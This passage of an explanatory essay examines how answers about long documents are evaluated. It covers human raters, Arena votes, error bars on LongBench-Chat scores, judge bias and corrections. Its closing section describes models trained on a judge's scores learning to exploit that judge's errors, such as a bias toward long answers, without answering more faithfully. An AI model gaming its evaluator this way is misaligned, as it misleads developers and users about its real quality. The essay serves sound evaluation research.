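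The rater also has to decide whether the missing point matters, since every summary leaves out nearly everything in the document. Whether a date is false doesn't depend on the reader, but one person may see a missing subplot as a serious fault where another sees a sensible cut.

Raters can also miss false claims of absence. If a model writes that a contract has no penalty clause, but the contract calls the penalty "liquidated damages", a search for "penalty" will seem to confirm the claim. The claim also looks like a careful finding, so a rater may be less suspicious of it than of an odd detail.

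The readers Kim and colleagues hired could make such judgments because they knew the whole book. One rejected a claim that a character confronts another, saying that she never does. No quotation can prove that something never happens in a book. Another reader pointed out that "an accurate citation would be the whole book" for claims about writing style.

The readers also complained about omissions in 52% to 85% of the summaries, depending on the model. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims, at 78%, but the readers complained of omissions in 65% of GPT-4's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Checking only the claims would have missed this difference. The readers also found that at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book, although Claude had the highest share of faithful claims, at 91%.

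These figures probably understate how often summaries leave out something important, because the readers mentioned omissions in general comments and didn't go through the book looking for them.

### Judging one clause at a time

Raters can at least become more consistent in checking what an answer does contain. Krishna and colleagues compared two ways to rate the faithfulness of 120 summaries, with three raters for each. In the coarse method, a rater gives the whole summary one score. In the fine method, a rater marks each clause as supported or not, and the score is the share of supported clauses.

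The standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 points out of 100 with the coarse method to 6.8 with the fine one on summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 on biomedical papers. Some of the drop is arithmetic, since two people who disagree about one clause in twenty differ by only five points. The coarse scores for the stories also came from an earlier study with its own raters. But both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order, and the fine scores gave more precise estimates of how well automatic metrics match human ratings.

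The fine method takes more work, so Krishna and colleagues tested having raters judge only a random half of the clauses. The resulting ranking of summaries correlated with the ranking from all clauses at a Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.89, while the spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. This trade-off is worthwhile if the summaries contain many errors, as they did in 2023. But if a newer model makes one false statement in twenty, a rater who judges a random half of the statements will miss the false one half the time. Judging fewer clauses also doesn't save any reading if the raters have to know the source first.

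Clause-by-clause judging also can't detect omissions, because a missing point has no clause to mark. A rater would need a separate list of what the answer should contain, written by someone who knows the document.

### Votes from ordinary users

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects more human judgments than a paid study could practically gather. A visitor sends a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. On November 22, 2026, the main text ranking of Arena (2026) included 9.2 million votes on 427 models.

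Some of Arena's data now comes from long documents. According to its *March 2026* (2026), a separate Document Arena launched that month, where users upload their own PDFs to get summaries or ask questions. The announcement doesn't give the length of the PDFs or the number of votes in the ranking.

Longer prompts have also become more common in Arena's votes overall. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its one-model chats into two-model comparisons, and it began counting those votes in May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes the new votes as coming from longer and harder requests, with earlier conversation as context. A longer request may not include a long document, so this is only indirect evidence about long documents.

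User votes have an advantage over expert ratings because the voter chose the document and has a reason for asking about it. An expert rating a summary of a lease has to guess what a tenant wants to know. Some users wrote the document or have worked with it for months, and may catch errors that no hired rater would notice. User votes reflect preference much more closely than scores against a reference answer do.

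Many people upload a long PDF because they don't want to read it. When they vote on answers, they can judge whether an answer is clear, well organised and relevant, but not whether it is true or complete. If both answers about a notice period miss an amendment that shortens it to 60 days, the voter will choose between two wrong answers based on style.

Comparing two answers helps when they differ. If one gives 90 days and the other 60, the voter learns that there is something to check. Suppose each model misses the amendment 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the answers will differ in 32% of comparisons and both will be wrong in only 4%. If the models always miss it together, both will be wrong in 20% of comparisons, and the voter will never see a difference that reveals the mistake. Even when the answers differ, many people will vote without opening the PDF.

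Voters have biases of their own. In the votes from converted chats, Arena found a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It corrects both in the statistical model behind its text and document rankings. In simplified form, this is

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ_A − θ_B + β·x + γ·z,

where p is the probability that model A, on the left, wins, and the θs are the strengths of the two models. x is 1 for a vote from a converted chat and 0 otherwise. z is 1 if only A comes from the same company as the earlier replies, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates β and γ along with the strengths, so that the rankings no longer reward position or company.

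Arena also publishes the document ranking with and without "style control", which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The company, then called LMArena, introduced a similar control for emotional tone. These corrections are useful, but they can remove only the effects of features included in the statistical model. They can't show how people would have voted if they had known about the amendment, and more votes don't help if most voters lack that information.

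Users who vote may also differ from those who don't. Arena reports more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations, or about 12 votes per 100. In the converted chats, Arena discards the comparison if the user skips the vote. That makes sense for a ranking, but it may exclude users who realised they couldn't tell which answer was right.

For long documents, it would help to ask voters whether they have read the document and to publish each group's rankings separately. If the rankings were nearly the same, uninformed votes would be much less of a worry.

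### Three kinds of help

Because reading a whole document takes so long, researchers often give raters a shortcut. The simplest is a reference answer, which LongBench-Chat's two student raters had. In LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues had reviewers choose an option, then showed them the correct answer and the evidence for it and asked whether the answer was objective and fully correct. Reviewers often couldn't find an answer in 15 minutes, but they could still check one this way. However, the question's author chose the evidence, so it will support the author's answer even if a later passage overrides it.

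The second kind of help is a summary of each part of the document. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), when their version of GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens. The model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. At each step, raters compared two outputs against the text the model had received, which was a section of the book at the lowest level and a group of earlier summaries at higher levels. The researchers estimated that having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

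Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the final summaries. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model's summary was better. They clearly preferred the summaries of the largest model trained on the assisted comparisons to those of a version trained only on human-written examples. This is good evidence that the assisted comparisons were informative, though the preferred model was also trained on more data.

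The people who read the full books also gave the summaries much lower ratings than raters had given the individual steps. Small losses add up over several rounds of summarising. If each round keeps 90% of the important points, three rounds keep only 73%, even though a rater would find little wrong with any one round.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only a short section and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A rater at the next level, who sees this summary and not the chapter, has no reason to doubt it. Wu and colleagues also point out that a slow build-up of love or resentment can disappear entirely, because each sign of it is too minor for a chapter summary.

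The third kind of help is to have a program find the relevant passages. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that selected sentences take a person much less effort to review than full passages. VeriTrail refers to sentences by number and then copies them from the source, so a model can't make up a quotation. Krishna and colleagues measured whether highlighted sentences help people. They planted errors, such as wrong names and negations, in 50 summaries of stories and left another 50 unchanged:

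| Highlighted sentences | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' κ) | Median time per clause | Time per clause, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 s | 116 s |
| Chosen by a program | 92% | 0.64 | 48 s | 85 s |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 s | 60 s |

Highlights made almost no difference overall, even when the researchers chose them by hand. They did save time on the first few clauses, before the raters knew the story. A rater who checks only one short answer per document never gets past that stage, so highlights could be more useful for a benchmark like LongBench-Chat than the overall result suggests.

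The stories were also short, at about 5,200 words, and a person can read one in 20 minutes. Nearly all the raters interviewed afterwards thought they had to read the whole source. With 100,000 words, they would probably rely far more on the highlights, so their mistakes would depend more on which sentences the program highlighted. In a separate test, the program's top three sentences included the one the researchers had marked as the best evidence only 61% of the time.

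Good quotations can also be too short. Kim and colleagues found that their readers' evidence often gave too little context for someone who hadn't read the book, for instance because it referred to characters as "he" or "she" instead of by name.

### When the rater and the judge miss the same passage

Summaries and retrieved passages carry the same risk as a shared reference answer. If the rater and the model judge both rely on this material, both can miss the same things, and their matching errors will count as agreement.

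A second dataset from Metropolitansky and Larson suggests how often preselected evidence is insufficient. It contains 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. Four hired raters could consult the nine or ten articles linked to each claim, while one researcher could consult all 1,479. For 13% of the claims, the linked articles weren't enough to decide.

Suppose a search program misses the decisive passage in 13% of cases. With the passage, the human rater is always right and the model judge is right 90% of the time. Without it, both make the same mistake. The share of cases in which they agree is

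0.87 × 0.90 + 0.13 = 0.91,

but the judge is correct in only 0.87 × 0.90, or 78%. A study that used the assisted rater as its standard would overstate the judge's accuracy by 13 points. Hiring more raters and giving them the same passages wouldn't reveal the problem.

Assisted ratings are still worth having, since the alternative is often no human rating at all. But a study that uses them should also have a few people read a sample of the documents in full, without help, and report how often their verdicts differ from the assisted ones. Researchers could also plant omissions the way Krishna and colleagues planted false statements. They would delete one important point from each of several answers that an expert considers complete, and count how often raters notice. They could then give the same altered answers to the model judge.

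## What an average over fifty questions can tell

LongBench-Chat averages a model's scores on fifty questions, and papers compare these averages to two decimal places, which is more precision than fifty questions can support. On plausible assumptions, two models must differ by about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and some of the gains in *LongAlign* are smaller. Papers rarely report the numbers readers need to check this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

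### Error bars for fifty questions

Think of the fifty questions as a random sample of everything people might ask about long documents. Another sample would contain a few more hard questions or a few more easy ones, and the same model would get a different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measures this variation with the standard error,

SE = s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the model's scores across questions and n is the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average.

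*LongAlign* gives average scores but not their standard deviation, s, so the value used here, 2.5 points, is an assumption. It would put about two thirds of a typical model's scores between 4 and 9. The standard error is then 2.5/√50, or 0.35, and the 95% interval is about ±0.7. A model with an average of 6.2 could have a true average anywhere from 5.5 to 6.9.

Comparisons are more precise when both models answer the same questions, because they tend to find the same ones hard. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is

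√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B),

where r is the correlation between their scores across questions. If r is 0.6, also an assumption, this comes to 0.32 and the interval is about ±0.6. With different questions for each model, it would be ±1.0.

These intervals are probably a bit too narrow. They use a normal approximation, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* usually understates the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. A popular alternative, the bootstrap, redraws questions from the sample many times, but most versions of it also gave intervals that were too narrow in Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 items. Bai and colleagues also picked their questions by hand, and no formula can show how the scores would change if another team had picked them.

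### Which of LongAlign's gains are clear

Applied to the published scores, the ±0.6 gives:

| Comparison in *LongAlign* | Scores | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long training data, then 10,000 examples | 3.73, 6.21 | 2.48 | 1.9 to 3.1 |
| LongAlpaca data, then LongAlign data | 4.46, 6.21 | 1.75 | 1.1 to 2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, then Llama 2 13B | 6.38, 7.02 | 0.64 | 0.0 to 1.3 |
| Without loss weighting, then with it | 5.76, 6.21 | 0.45 | −0.2 to 1.1 |
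| 5,000 long examples, then 10,000 | 5.97, 6.21 | 0.24 | −0.4 to 0.9 |

Long training data clearly helps, and the choice of dataset clearly matters. The benefit of the larger model is borderline. The last two gains could easily be due to chance.

Bai and colleagues save training time by packing several examples into one long sequence. With ordinary averaging, an example then counts for more if it shares its pack with few others or has a long answer. Loss weighting, one of the paper's main technical proposals, gives every example the same influence. Bai and colleagues credit it with an improvement of about 5% to 10% on LongBench-Chat, which they call significant.

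The 0.45 gain from loss weighting on ChatGLM may well be real. Loss weighting also raised Llama 2 7B's score, from 5.89 to 6.10, and two gains in the same direction are better evidence than one. But the two gains average 0.33, with an interval of at least ±0.4, which includes zero. The result also depends on the assumed correlation between the models' scores. The two ChatGLM models differ only in how they weight the loss, so their scores could be more similar than usual, and if r were 0.8, the gain of 0.45 would be just large enough to count as clear. Publishing each model's fifty scores would let readers calculate the correlation without further testing.

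A larger benchmark would help more. A developer needs about 190 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.45, and about 680 for a gain of 0.24. With fifty questions, the gain must be about 0.9 for the same chance. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes three larger current tests: AA-LCR, with 100 questions; LongBench v2, with 503; and LOONG, with 1,600 on sets of financial reports, legal cases and papers. Even with 100 questions, a model that gets half of them right has an interval of about ±10 percentage points.

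None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. The table compares single runs, and if Bai and colleagues had retrained a model with the examples in a different order, its score might have changed by a few tenths.

### Why a second judge run hardly helps

GPT-4 rates every LongBench-Chat answer twice, but both ratings are for the same answers to the same fifty questions. Extending Miller's formula to include the judge, the variance of the average is

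(V_question + V_answer/K + V_judge/(K·J))/n,

where K is the number of answers the model writes to each question and J is the number of ratings per answer. V_question reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. V_answer reflects how much its answers to one question vary in quality, and V_judge how much the judge's ratings of one answer vary.

Suppose these are 4.5, 1.5 and 0.25, which add up to 6.25, the square of 2.5. Doubling one number at a time has very different effects:

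| What the developer doubles | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.354 |
| Ratings per answer | 0.350 |
| Answers per question, with one rating each | 0.328 |
| Questions | 0.250 |

All three kinds of doubling need 100 ratings, so judging costs about the same for each. LongBench-Chat uses the one that lowers the standard error least. Even if GPT-4 rated each answer a thousand times, the standard error would only fall to 0.346.

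Repeated runs can also make a result look more stable than it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, describes a test case with the model's randomness setting at zero. The case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite result in all three runs six days later.

### One model, very different scores

Comparing scores from different papers adds errors unrelated to the number of questions. On the English questions, *LongPO* gives GLM-4-9B-Chat 5.67 out of 10, while *ChatGLM* (2024), Zhipu AI's report on its own models, gives it 76.8 out of 100, or about 7.7. The two-point gap is almost as large as the whole effect of LongAlign's long training data. Since the model and the questions are the same, the gap must come from the procedure or from randomness in the answers, and randomness alone would hardly move an average over forty questions that far.

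Papers can differ in at least three ways:

- **Judge.** Early papers use versions of GPT-4, while Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o. One judge may give a 6 where another gives an 8.
- **Scale.** If a paper multiplies ratings by ten, 72.6 out of 100 means an average rating of 7.26. If it stretches the scale so that a rating of 1 becomes 0, the same 72.6 means 7.53. The difference is larger than the gain from doubling LongAlign's data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples.
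- **Truncation.** Someone who cuts off the end of an overlong text, instead of the middle as Bai and colleagues do, may remove the last act of a film script, along with the answer to a question about how the film ends.

Dividing by ten reverses the change of scale, but the effect of changing the judge is harder to undo, because a new judge may not shift every model's score by the same amount.

Mohammadi's pilot study, from November 2026, shows how this can affect a ranking. It uses thirty test cases, each with a three-part question and reference material that covers some or all of the parts. A model should answer the covered parts from the material and make no claim about the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times, and two judges scored the same answers:

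| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 44% | +10 points (+1 to +19) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 32% | −2 points (−11 to +8) |

Haiku has a clear lead when it is the judge, but not when Sonnet is. Sonnet was stricter about correct answers that included an extra unsupported claim. When Sonnet replaced Haiku as judge, the share of covered parts found to have such claims rose from 25% to 56% for Haiku's answers, but only from 26% to 41% for Llama's. Haiku favoring its own answers would explain this, but so would a difference in how Haiku and Llama write, and Mohammadi says the data can't separate the two explanations.

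Mohammadi also calls the result fragile, because the first interval barely excludes zero. Both judges come from Anthropic, and a judge from another company might give a third result. A clear lead with one judge and an unclear lead with the other doesn't prove that they disagree about the ranking. Still, switching judges in the pilot lowered Haiku's score by 24 points and Llama's by 12, which is a good reason not to correct for a change of judge by subtracting the same number from every model's score.

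### Correcting the judge with a few human ratings

People don't have to rate every answer to correct a judge. Suppose a judge gives a model's fifty answers an average of 7.4, and people rate fifteen of them, chosen at random. On those fifteen, the judge's average is 7.2 and the human average is 6.6, so the judge is too generous by 0.6. The corrected score is 7.4 − 0.6, or 6.8. In symbols, with m human ratings h and the judge's ratings j of the same answers,

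corrected score = (judge's mean over all answers) + (1/m) Σ(hᵢ − jᵢ).

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. It works even if the judge is biased in unknown ways, but the answers that people rate must be a random sample. If they rate only short answers, the correction will be wrong for long ones.

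The corrected score has its own error. If human scores have a standard deviation of s_h across all N questions, and the human-minus-judge differences have one of s_d, its variance is

s_h²/N + s_d²(1/m − 1/N).

The first term is the error from having only N questions, which no correction can remove. With an s_h of 2.5 and an s_d of 1.5, the 95% intervals are:

| Answers that people rate | Human ratings alone | Judge with correction |
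|---|---|---|
| 15 of 50 | ±1.3 | ±0.9 |
| 30 of 50 | ±0.9 | ±0.8 |
| 30 of 1,000 | ±0.9 | ±0.6 |

The judge adds little once people have rated thirty of the fifty answers. It is much more useful on a large benchmark, where human ratings remove the judge's bias and the judge's scores reduce the error caused by variation between questions.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) generalizes the correction by multiplying the judge's scores by a number λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, so a developer can choose a low value for a poor judge. For right-or-wrong verdicts, developers can also use the judge's error rates to correct the estimate. However, Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference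 gives less variable results in large samples.

Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that, with very few human ratings, the correction was sometimes worse than using those ratings alone. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 ratings per model and recommends at least 30. For LongBench-Chat, a rater would need about 72 hours to read thirty of the documents. Raters who only compare answers with the expert's reference would work much faster, but anything the expert missed would then carry over into the corrected score.

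The 150 human ratings that come with LongBench-Chat can't serve as the sample because they are already in the judge's prompt as scored examples, and they are ratings of other models' answers.

Skipping the correction is risky even when a judge agrees well with people, as Arawjo's simulations show. On five-point scales, the risk of finding a difference between two equally good systems was highest when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is likely because a judge with little random error but a small, consistent bias agrees well with people and also makes the bias look like a real difference.

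In one of Arawjo's examples, with simulated scores, a student tests whether telling a writing tool to use plainer prose improves its texts. The texts become shorter and better, but the judge's scores are biased toward long texts. They show a difference of −0.08 points out of 25, although the judge's agreement with human ratings is 0.83. After a correction based on fifteen texts from each version, the plainer version leads by 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The true gain in the simulation was 1.5. The same problem could occur on LongBench-Chat when two chat models give answers of different lengths.

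### Old questions and high scores

The benchmark also gets worse with age. The Wikipedia pages and film scripts behind the LooGLE questions were recent when Bai and colleagues chose them, but the training data of a model built in 2026 may well include them. The benchmark's data is public, so training data may also include the questions and the experts' answers.

If a model has memorised five reference answers and gets a 10 on each instead of a 6, its average rises by 0.4. That is nearly as much as the gain from loss weighting, even though the model reads no better. Withholding the documents would reveal some memorisation, since a model should then do badly on nearly every question. A stricter test is to change a few names and dates in each document and its reference answer, and see whether the model still gives the original ones, which would mean it is answering from memory.

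Strong models already had similar scores in 2024. On the English questions, *ChatGLM* reports 87.7 out of 100 for Claude 3 Opus, 87.3 for GLM-4 and 87.2 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Scores usually vary less near the top of a scale, but even with a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of ten, detecting the gap between first and third place would take more than 5,000 questions.

*ChatGLM* also reports that GLM-4 scored 84.0 on the Chinese questions, against 82.7 for Claude 3 Opus, the best of its rivals. There are only ten Chinese questions, so the interval on that difference is at least ±14 points. Even the rise from 71.4 to 82.1 between two versions of GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance.

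*LongPO*, from February 2025, reports some of the latest published scores. Of the models the paper scored itself, Qwen2 72B did best, with 7.72. The paper uses only the forty English questions, which widens the interval on a difference between scores to about ±0.7. The version of GLM-4-9B with a million-token window scores 0.64 lower than the ordinary version. *LongPO* presents this as a loss of instruction-following ability, but the difference is within the interval and could be chance.

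The same interval makes it hard to interpret *LongPO*'s own results. Its training method raised Mistral 7B's score from 4.10 to 5.42 in the first round, a clear gain. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average over several RULER tasks rose from 72.2 to 81.6, while the LongBench-Chat score fell from 5.80 to 5.75. The training may have improved retrieval without improving the answers, but the data would also fit a real gain of half a point.

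High scores make models hard to compare, even without contamination. If two models both get a 10 on the same 42 of the fifty questions, the comparison depends on the remaining eight. A model that scores two points higher on each of those leads by only 0.32 on average, and a few flawed reference answers among the eight could reverse the order. Harder questions would be a better remedy than a stricter judge, which would lower the scores but might not distinguish the two models.

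### Training on a judge's scores

Developers also use judges to train models, and a model can then improve its score by learning to produce what the judge scores highly. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's real quality plus an independent error that varies as much as quality does. A developer has the judge score ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that answer scores about 2.2 units above a typical one, where a unit is the standard deviation of real quality. Only half of this difference, about 1.1 units, is real quality, and the rest is error in the answer's favour.

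A test judge with exactly the same errors as the first judge would measure the full gain of 2.2. The measured gain would be about 1.6 if the two judges' errors correlated at 0.5, and 1.1 if their errors were unrelated. Over many training examples, a model can also learn to exploit a judge's consistent error, such as a bias toward long answers.

A judge of answers about long documents may not have learned to check them against the text. *LongRM* examines which parts of the prompt existing reward models attend to and finds that they fail to connect an answer with the relevant passages. Training on such scores does little to reward faithfulness to the document, and a test judge that doesn't see the document may not detect unfaithful answers.

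In LongReward, Zhang and colleagues took the sensible precaution of training on GLM-4's scores and testing with GPT-4o. Two judges from different companies probably share fewer errors than two versions of one model, though both may give higher scores to detailed answers. The LongBench-Chat scores alone don't establish that the training worked, because the gains of 2.8 and 4.4 points out of 100 are both within the ±6-point margin of error for fifty questions.

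The human comparison of Llama's answers is much stronger evidence. If the two raters gave one verdict per question, the trained model won 27 comparisons, lost 4 and tied 19. Chance would produce a result that lopsided less than once in 10,000 tries. People who compare two answers side by side can notice improvements that hardly change an average score, so fifty questions may be enough for this kind of comparison. But the two authors who did the rating applied the training judge's criteria. Raters who had read the documents and didn't know those criteria would better test whether the model learned to write better answers or only to satisfy that judge.
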